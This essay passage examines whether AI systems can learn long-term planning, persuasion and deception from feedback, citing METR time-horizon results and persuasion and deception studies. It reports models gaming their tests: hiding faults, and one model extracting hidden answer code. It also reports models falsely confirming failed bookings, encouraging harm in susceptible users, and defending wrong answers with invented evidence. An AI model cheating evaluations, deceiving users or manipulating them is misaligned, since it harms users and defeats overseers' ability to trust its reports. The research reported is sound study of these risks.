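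Whether practice at short-term forecasting helps with long-term forecasting depends largely on whether the same things matter over both periods. A restaurant's takings tomorrow depend on the weather and the day of the week, while its takings in ten years depend on whether the neighbourhood changes and who inherits the business. A forecaster would learn little about those long-term factors from making a thousand accurate forecasts for tomorrow. But some habits are useful over any period, such as checking the assumption on which a whole plan rests.

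Christiano also distinguished two kinds of transfer that are easily confused. A system might carry its skill over from short periods to long ones, but not from things people can measure to things they cannot. For instance, a system that learned to forecast sales a week, a month and a year ahead might forecast them well five years ahead, yet have learned nothing about whether the product is good for the customers.

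In a reply to Barak and Edelman, Christiano described how feedback could come to cover longer periods. For example, a company might train an AI system to write software and score each program by what happens in the first hour after release. This rewards good programs, but also programs that hide faults or delete complaints for an hour. Suppose the company discovers some of these tricks weeks later, marks them as failures and trains the system on them. The system may learn to stop hiding faults, or it may learn to hide them only in ways that nobody will discover within weeks. In the second case, the company has begun to reward success over weeks, even though it only wanted a short task done. The period grows each time the company corrects a trick that took longer to find.

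One critic objected that a business would notice such problems because they would cost it money. Christiano replied that the company would indeed notice, and that retraining the system is a quick way to make a costly problem go away. He put the chance that tampering of this kind would become a significant problem at 40%, which he called a wild guess. The argument may explain how a system could get some practice over longer periods, but the extra feedback still arrives slowly and only covers the tricks that people eventually find. (Christiano has a separate argument about systems that hide long-term goals.)

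Someone else asked how a system trained only on short tasks could learn anything practical about long-term planning. Christiano answered that language models are trained to predict the next word, yet have a reasonable understanding of how the world changes over long periods.

### Pretraining as second-hand experience

A language model can learn about slow processes because people have already waited for the results and written them down. A chief executive may handle five mergers in a career, while a model can read about thousands, including what happened to the companies ten years later. Pretraining on forecasts from one year and news from a later year gives the model both predictions and their outcomes in the same training run.

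The record even includes outcomes that the people involved never saw. Emergency physicians rarely see how their treatment turned out, but a medical journal may publish a study that followed thousands of their patients. A diplomat may never find out what the other side would have conceded, but historians can read both governments' files fifty years later.

This partly fixes delayed and missing feedback, but it does little about misleading feedback. Founders whose companies succeed write memoirs that credit their own decisions, while most of those who made the same decisions and failed write nothing. Doctors wrote for centuries that bloodletting cured fevers. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so it rewards reproducing common mistakes rather than correcting them. A model can still detect that later texts contradict earlier ones. But it cannot learn from texts what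 nobody recorded, such as the signs of infection that the neonatal nurses recognised before researchers interviewed them.

Reading about a skill is also different from having it. A model may have read every textbook on negotiation and still fail to use the right idea at the right moment. If RL on mathematics or programming teaches a model to check its work and drop failing approaches, those habits could help it use what it has read about other subjects.

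### Does training on mathematics, code or games carry over?

Skills do transfer between tasks to some extent, and the training method matters. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) took language models with further training in mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Models trained by RL did much better outside mathematics than models trained to imitate worked solutions, and the imitation-trained models often lost abilities they had before. A likely reason is that RL strengthens some of the model's own answers, whereas imitation trains it to produce someone else's.

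Practice on games can also transfer to other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Bo Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model by having it play Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card version of the game, against itself. They reported improvements of 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning, although the training contained no mathematics problems. Part of the gain may have come from habits the model already had, as with the Qwen model that improved after training on random rewards.

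Researchers disagree about how much RL adds, even within mathematics. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models matched or beat them with hundreds. This suggests that RL had mainly made the models more reliable at things they could already do. Wen and colleagues replied that with hundreds of attempts, a model often reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead.

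The first view is less discouraging for transfer than it sounds. If pretraining has already given a model some knowledge of strategy or persuasion, training it to use that knowledge more reliably would make it more skilled. However, the tests in these studies mostly consist of short questions with known answers. They show that skill can transfer from one subject to another, but provide much less evidence about whether it can transfer from tasks with quick feedback to tasks with slow feedback.

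### The length of task AI can complete

The best-known evidence on longer work comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. Human experts first do each task while METR times them. METR then tests an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve:

chance of success = σ(b × log₂(h ÷ t))

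Here t is the time the task takes a person, b is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns any number into a probability. The time horizon h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and b is 0.7, the system succeeds at about 80% of two-hour tasks and about 20% of 32-hour tasks.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the system spends on them. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The system's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and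 sometimes completed the rest.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published new estimates using longer tasks and some more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

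The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves to the data lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

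Cheating can matter more than any of this. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited the test, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

### Long tasks without a clear check

A week-long programming task is long for a person, but its feedback is mostly quick because the system can run its program every few minutes and read the error messages. METR's time horizon therefore measures how much connected work a system can do, not how long it can go without finding out whether it is right. A two-year business strategy might take only a week to write, but its results would take much longer to appear.

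METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found exponential growth outside software, in areas including self-driving and operating a computer, although the time horizons themselves differed widely. These areas still have fairly clear measures of success. METR notes that systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

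The November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new tests of AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models scored arguments less well than people did, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff finding none of the tests useful, but the improvement over the year seems clear.

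Work inside organisations shows a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures on real work from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those that models could complete at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The comparison uses estimates that others derived from a general index of AI ability, so the extrapolation may account for some of the gap.

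Besides poor transfer, missing context could also explain the rest. Employees know their projects, colleagues and customers, while METR times people who are new to the task. A model may fail at real work because nobody told it something that everyone in the office knows. Better access to documents and conversations would fix that problem but not poor judgement.

If Ngo is right, judgement should improve as systems get better at tasks with quick feedback. The year's progress in designing tests fits this but doesn't prove it, because developers may also have trained the newer models on human ratings of similar work. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects that trends on tasks that are hard to check will remain difficult to establish. Even these tasks are fairly kind, because an expert can read a proposed test and decide whether it is useful. A strategy for the next two years, by contrast,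 may look excellent to every expert and still fail.

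## Persuasion

Persuasion can mean anything from changing an answer on a survey to talking someone into giving away their savings. The feedback a persuader gets depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Feedback | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shift a stated opinion in one conversation | The person's answers to the same question before and after | Minutes |
| Obtain a small but costly act, such as a donation | Whether the person does it | Minutes |
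| Change a belief or behaviour for months | A later survey or record, if anyone collects it | Months |
| Get someone to act against their own interest | Rare successes, often hidden or disputed | Varies |

A system could practise shifting opinions or asking for small donations thousands of times a day and count the results. It would get much less useful feedback on changing people's views lastingly or persuading them to do things that harm them. Fraud is a partial exception, because a fraudster soon knows whether the victim has paid. But someone who tries to talk an engineer into leaking company secrets may get only one attempt, since the engineer may report it.

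Even fast feedback is useful only if somebody collects it, and most human persuaders never do.

### What campaign professionals learn

Experience seems to teach political professionals little about which messages persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 practitioners and more than 21,000 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better.

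The study tested whether people could pick persuasive messages, not whether they could persuade anyone themselves. A canvasser might be good at talking to voters without being able to say which argument works, much as fire commanders can recognise danger without being able to explain how. But choosing messages is a large part of a campaign strategist's job.

Campaigners seldom learn what worked because they see little of the effect their work has on votes. A canvasser sees how a voter reacts on the doorstep, but not how the voter votes or would have voted without the visit. A strategist sees the election result, which has many causes besides the campaign's choices.

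The effects are also small. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and ran nine more. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Even after many conversations, a canvasser who changes almost nobody's vote has very little to learn from.

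Some advertisements work better than others, but the differences are too small for a campaign to notice unaided. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on 617 advertisements in 2018 and 2020. In the 2020 presidential race, the average advertisement changed people's immediate voting intentions by 0.8 percentage points, and the effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. According to *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* (Lempinen, 2024), campaigns have traditionally shown advertisements to a focus group of 10 or 15 people and then followed their instincts. A group of that size is too small to reveal a difference of several points, let alone a fraction of one.

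The lessons campaigners learn can soon be out of date. Advertisements about issues were highly effective in the 2018 congressional races but not in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues also tested popular theories, such as whether advertisements should attack the opponent, provide facts or use testimonials, and found at best limited support for any of them. David Broockman, who worked on all these studies, told Lempinen that "the answer basically changes all the time". This may be why long experience did not help practitioners predict which messages would work.

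Experiments solve much of the problem. Specialist firms show advertisements to thousands of people and can often identify the most persuasive one within a day. The canvassing organisation Working America used early field experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. Some groups of voters can therefore respond even when the average effect is zero. Campaigners fail to find these groups in large part because they lack feedback and their samples are small, and a machine could overcome both problems.

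### Why persuasion might suit machine learning

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded METR, argued in 2021 that persuasion is well suited to machine learning. A conversation lasts only minutes or hours, and a company with many users can collect a lot of feedback. Even if the reward depended on what people thought several days later, learning to persuade would be much easier than learning to act in the world over years. A system could start by imitating skilled people, and listeners' replies would show early on whether an argument was working. Barnes therefore thought that highly persuasive systems might arrive several years before systems capable of long-term strategic planning.

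Barnes also gave reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in important ways through short conversations with strangers they have no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, so an AI companion or assistant that someone talks to for months might influence them more than a brilliant stranger would. But feedback on how opinions change over years is hard to get, so the argument from plentiful feedback is strongest for short conversations, where Barnes expected people to be most resistant.

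### What makes a model more persuasive

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much feedback and other methods make language models more persuasive. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

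| Change | Average gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 |
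| Training on successful conversations, for open models | 0.3 (not clearly above zero) |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference came from how OpenAI trained them after pretraining. OpenAI has not published the details, so nobody outside the company can tell which part of that training made the newer version more persuasive.

The reward model is the most direct test of Barnes's argument because it was trained on people's reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 conversations to train it to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, possibly because their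 drafts were too similar to offer much choice. Feedback from tens of thousands of conversations helped, but far less than self-play did in chess. Using the feedback to retrain the persuading model, rather than just to choose among its drafts, might achieve more.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern in a smaller experiment, reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Training a small model to imitate persuasive texts increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations, while further training on pairs of more and less persuasive texts added nothing detectable. The two studies are hard to compare because this one used single texts rather than conversations, started from a different kind of model, and did not use a reward model to choose replies. Texts by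 GPT-4 did no better than neutral texts, which suggests that reading was a weak form of persuasion in this experiment.

The small effect of personalisation is surprising, since many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models only limited information, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, and richer information might make personalisation more persuasive.

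The researchers randomly told models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, and providing information worked best. Two methods from research on human persuasion, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (listening sympathetically and sharing personal stories), did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

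Overall, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They also estimated that about 30% of the claims made with the most persuasive combination would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average one.

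The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But training for persuasion does little to discourage false claims that listeners don't notice. In a later experiment, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied.

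### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 typed conversations in total, that tested whether AI was more persuasive than skilled people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with a human persuader or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue using facts and evidence.

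The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, tournament winners, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which policy positions everyone would argue for, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research. The tournament winners were the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed in four rounds. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters, tournament winners and canvassers all competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

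| Persuaders | Number | Feedback on how persuasive they were | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | None in the study | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Only whether they had advanced | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | None | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Results of their earlier conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

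The AI was more persuasive than every human group. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average.

The canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners, who had held only about 13 practice conversations. Thousands of conversations at work seem to have given the canvassers little advantage at this task. However, they were used to asking for money in person, so some of their skill may not have carried over to typing about policy.

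Coaching gave 43 of the debaters the feedback that persuaders usually lack. In two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5. When the researchers compared each group with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

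People may still be able to learn persuasion from good feedback. Each debater had only about 20 scored conversations to learn from, far too few to tell a slightly better argument from a more receptive listener. A fairer test would give people hundreds of scored conversations over several months.

### Better skill or faster writing

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested another version of the AI that had to match the debaters' approximate message length and response time. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

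Most of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. The limits reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also felt they had learned less and found its arguments weaker. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much. Across the groups, the number of claims closely tracked the shift in opinion. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and the AI.

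But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The increase the researchers report implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12, so either their claims were more effective or they did something else well. The researchers also did not vary the number of claims on its own. The limits changed the length, speed and content of the AI's messages together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

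These results show little sign that AI has discovered a better persuasion technique than the best debaters use. Even so, the slowed AI matched elite debaters who had researched the topics and received coaching, though nobody had trained it specifically to persuade in short messages. Feedback from people had helped it in one indirect way, because its instructions used the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study. That experiment involved tens of thousands of people, and no debater could have run it alone.

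The AI's speed is an advantage for manipulation, whether or not it counts as skill. It may matter less where people expect short messages, such as texts from a political campaign. The study also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not use prepared answers. They might have closed part of the gap if they had been able to paste in facts from a library.

This helps explain why an earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found no advantage for AI. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. The review's search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, so newer models may be more persuasive. Seven of the 12 comparisons also used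 a single written message rather than a conversation, and a model's speed is no help when people can take as long as they like to write one short text.

The format explanation is plausible but not proven. When Hölbling and colleagues compared conversations with single messages, they found no significant difference in how persuasive models were relative to people. They did find a difference after also accounting for the type of model and the subject, but 12 results are too few for such a complicated analysis. Results also varied a lot between studies, so an average difference close to zero does not mean that models and people were equally persuasive in every study.

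### Donations

People can change their opinion on a survey without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

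This is stronger evidence than the policy debates in one respect, because fundraisers get quick and accurate feedback at work. They know within minutes whether someone has agreed to give, so their learning environment is much kinder than a political canvasser's. The AI still had more than three times their effect.

However, these canvassers were used to meeting donors in person, where their voice and smile may account for much of their persuasiveness. The researchers also told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, because an earlier study had found that such messages were effective at getting people to act. They did not test a slowed AI on donations, so nobody knows how much of its lead came from speed.

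An AI that is good at changing opinions may not be good at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action. A developer who rewarded a system only for changing survey answers could therefore train it to use the wrong approach for raising money or organising a protest. Rewarding it for donations or signatures, which are also easy to count, would avoid this problem. Other experiments have found that AI can get people to sign petitions and make purchases, so its effect on behaviour is not limited to one charity.

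### Lasting change

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, the researchers behind the comparison with experts contacted their participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversations on policy:

| Persuader | Shift straight after the conversation (points) | Shift at follow-up (points) |
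|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (not clearly above zero) |

The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision participants made about donating.

A shift of 1.9 points is small but not trivial for one conversation of about 15 minutes. The average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved voting intentions by 0.8 points immediately after people watched it. But opinions on policy are usually easier to change than votes, and the participants were paid to hold a long discussion that many people would avoid in daily life.

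Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect showed no sign of fading after two months. People may keep a correction of a specific factual mistake longer than a new opinion on taxes or immigration, because they remember the evidence or stop looking for support for the old belief.

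Training a system to produce lasting change would be much harder than training it to win a single conversation. If every method's effect shrank in the same proportion as the AI's, two methods that differed by 1 point at first would differ by about 0.15 points after ten months. Detecting that difference would take about 46 times as many people, by the formula used for the canvasser. The developer would also have to wait ten months for each round of results, and nearly a third of the participants in the policy experiments did not answer the follow-up survey.

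A developer could instead reward immediate changes and hope that the most persuasive methods also have the longest-lasting effects. The follow-up gives this some support, because the AI was more persuasive than people both immediately and months later. But it compared AI with people, so it provides little evidence about which of two AI methods would have longer-lasting effects.

People may also talk to the same AI system hundreds of times. Repeated conversations could keep an opinion from fading, or people could get used to the system's arguments and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether the effects build up. The experiments so far have not tested Barnes's concern about companions and assistants that people come to trust, because all the persuaders were strangers.

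### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The policy experiments do not test this prediction, because changing a survey answer is hardly an act and is not against the person's interest. The donation experiment comes closer to testing it, because the canvassers were trained, the AI's lead was large, and participants gave up real money. But they gave up at most £1, which they had only just received, and many people are glad to give to a charity that helps children.

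An experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis, tested self-interest more directly. People earned money for answering quiz questions correctly while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more successful than human persuaders who were paid for results. When it argued for wrong answers, people made more mistakes and earned less, acting against their own interest without knowing it, as most victims of fraud do. However, the sums were again small, and the human persuaders were online workers rather than trained professionals.

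No experiment has yet compared AI with trained persuaders at persuading people to do something that clearly harms them. The prediction as worded has therefore not been refuted, though the evidence on small sums points against it. The evidence is stronger against the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought trained people were already close to the limit of persuasive skill, but AI clearly outperformed every group of experts in typed conversation. The tie with the slowed AI supports a narrower version of their view, that people may be close to the limit of what anyone can achieve with short messages at human speed.

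Persuading people to make larger sacrifices may still be different. People have good reason to be suspicious when a stranger asks for their savings or their employer's secrets, and they can ask a friend or end the conversation. More facts might not help much if they don't trust the stranger. Some fraudsters gain trust by building a relationship over months, but a system learning to do this would have fewer attempts to learn from and get feedback on each one much later.

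Researchers cannot ethically try to talk volunteers out of their savings, so evidence on persuading people to make large sacrifices will probably have to come from real crimes. Fraud records would show how much victims lost, but many victims never report the fraud, and nobody records how many people ignored the same message.

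## Deception

Deception means causing someone to believe something false because the false belief serves the deceiver's aim. For example, a fraudster who collects for an invented charity deceives donors, whereas a fundraiser who makes a moving appeal for a real one does not, because donors could learn every relevant fact and still give.

An honest mistake isn't deception, since the speaker believes it too. Flattery is closer to deception, but a flatterer gains from agreeing with people whether or not they are right, while a deceiver needs them to be wrong. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) gives the example of a language model that wrongly tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack accurate information. It may have seen contrary evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective,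 such as keeping the user engaged, that is easier to achieve if the user believes the claim. The model makes the same claim in all three cases, so a test of deception has to establish what information the model had and what it stood to gain.

How hard deception is to learn depends largely on how long the false belief has to last:

| | One exchange | Sustained deception |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | One judge, who decides on the spot | Several people, who compare notes and check records |
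| What has to hold up | One claim | Every claim, against the others and the evidence |
| Feedback | Whether the judge accepted the claim, within minutes | Usually none for months, then perhaps exposure |
| Cost of failure | One rejected claim | The whole deception, and often the deceiver's reputation |

If a deceiver tells ten people ten versions of a story, there are 45 pairs of versions that could contradict each other. Even someone with only a 1% chance of exposure at each meeting has just a 37% chance of getting through 100 meetings undetected. If the chance of exposure at each meeting is 0.1%, the chance of staying undetected is 90%.

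### How well people detect lies

Most research on human deception studies single exchanges, in which people are bad at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths. The judges had to decide on the spot, without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

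Based on these figures, a liar has little to gain from skill. Judges disbelieved 47% of lies but also 39% of truths, so lying made a speaker only eight percentage points less likely to be believed. A liar who seemed exactly as honest as a truthful person would gain only those eight points.

Professionals were no better than other people at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, assessed the same statements as non-experts. The average difference was 0.025 standard deviations in the non-experts' favour, which was indistinguishable from zero. People detected lies about as well from a written transcript as from video with sound, so an AI that lies in text may gain little from having no face or voice.

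Judges may perform this poorly because they rely on the wrong cues, or because liars give few valid cues. These match the two explanations of weak expertise in general. Hartwig and Bond compared them in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) and concluded that weak cues were the main reason. If so, there would also be a low limit on how well a machine could detect lies by watching people's behaviour, however much it practised.

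Outside the laboratory, people can use evidence other than the liar's behaviour. When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie, they rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved while lying. They had usually discovered the lie days, weeks or months later, with the help of physical evidence or another person. An accountant with the bank statements may therefore still catch a liar who can fool almost anyone for five minutes.

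### What liars and judges learn from experience

A customs officer who waves a smuggler through will probably never find out. An officer who searches an honest traveller learns of one mistake, but not how many smugglers have already passed. The psychologist Paul Ekman lists inadequate feedback from errors among the reasons people are bad at detecting lies. Better feedback would have limited benefit if behaviour offers few valid cues, but it could teach officers to rely on documents instead.

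Liars get poor feedback too. Bond and DePaulo note that most everyday lies are small and that listeners often play along to keep a conversation pleasant. A liar may mistake this politeness for belief. Even when a lie fails, the listener seldom explains why. A job applicant who invents a qualification may never hear back, and so cannot tell whether the employer checked with the university, noticed an odd date or preferred someone else.

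AI developers could remove many of these gaps. They can generate statements whose truth they know, have one model defend them and another judge them, and score both models after every exchange. But the best-known cases of models learning to mislead came from training in which the judge had too little information.

### How training can teach a model to mislead

A model can learn to deceive even if nobody wants it to. Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. If the assistant reports the error, the annoyed user gives it a thumbs-down, but if it falsely confirms the booking, the user gives it a thumbs-up. Training on these ratings rewards the model for the user's false belief, which makes false confirmations more likely even if the model has no plan to deceive.

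In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is now well out of date, on feedback from users played by other language models. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

In another setting, the model acted as a therapist to simulated users who were tempted by something harmful, such as drug abuse. Some users rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage everyone when all users rewarded this, but when only 2% did, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. This policy earned the most reward because it pleased both groups.

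The experiment shows that training can lead a model to find and exploit a small group of susceptible people, but it does not show how many real people would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues considered their simulated feedback plausible for at least a minority of users.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using reward models or simple tests in place of human raters during training. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more money for correct verdicts.

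| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, model of general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Story questions, model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 18.3 points more after training |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. On the story questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

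Later work cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off after a few hundred words. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it because it was given none of the story. This left almost nothing to reward except convincing arguments.

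Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies cut long texts to save computing power, and that real raters often lack the time to check a long document. The critics agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

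Both results are consistent with misleading feedback. A model learns to sound right when raters cannot check its answers, but may learn to give correct answers when they can. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about questions that a rater can easily check, but more relevant to long legal documents or business plans, which few raters would read in full.

### Competition and knowing lies

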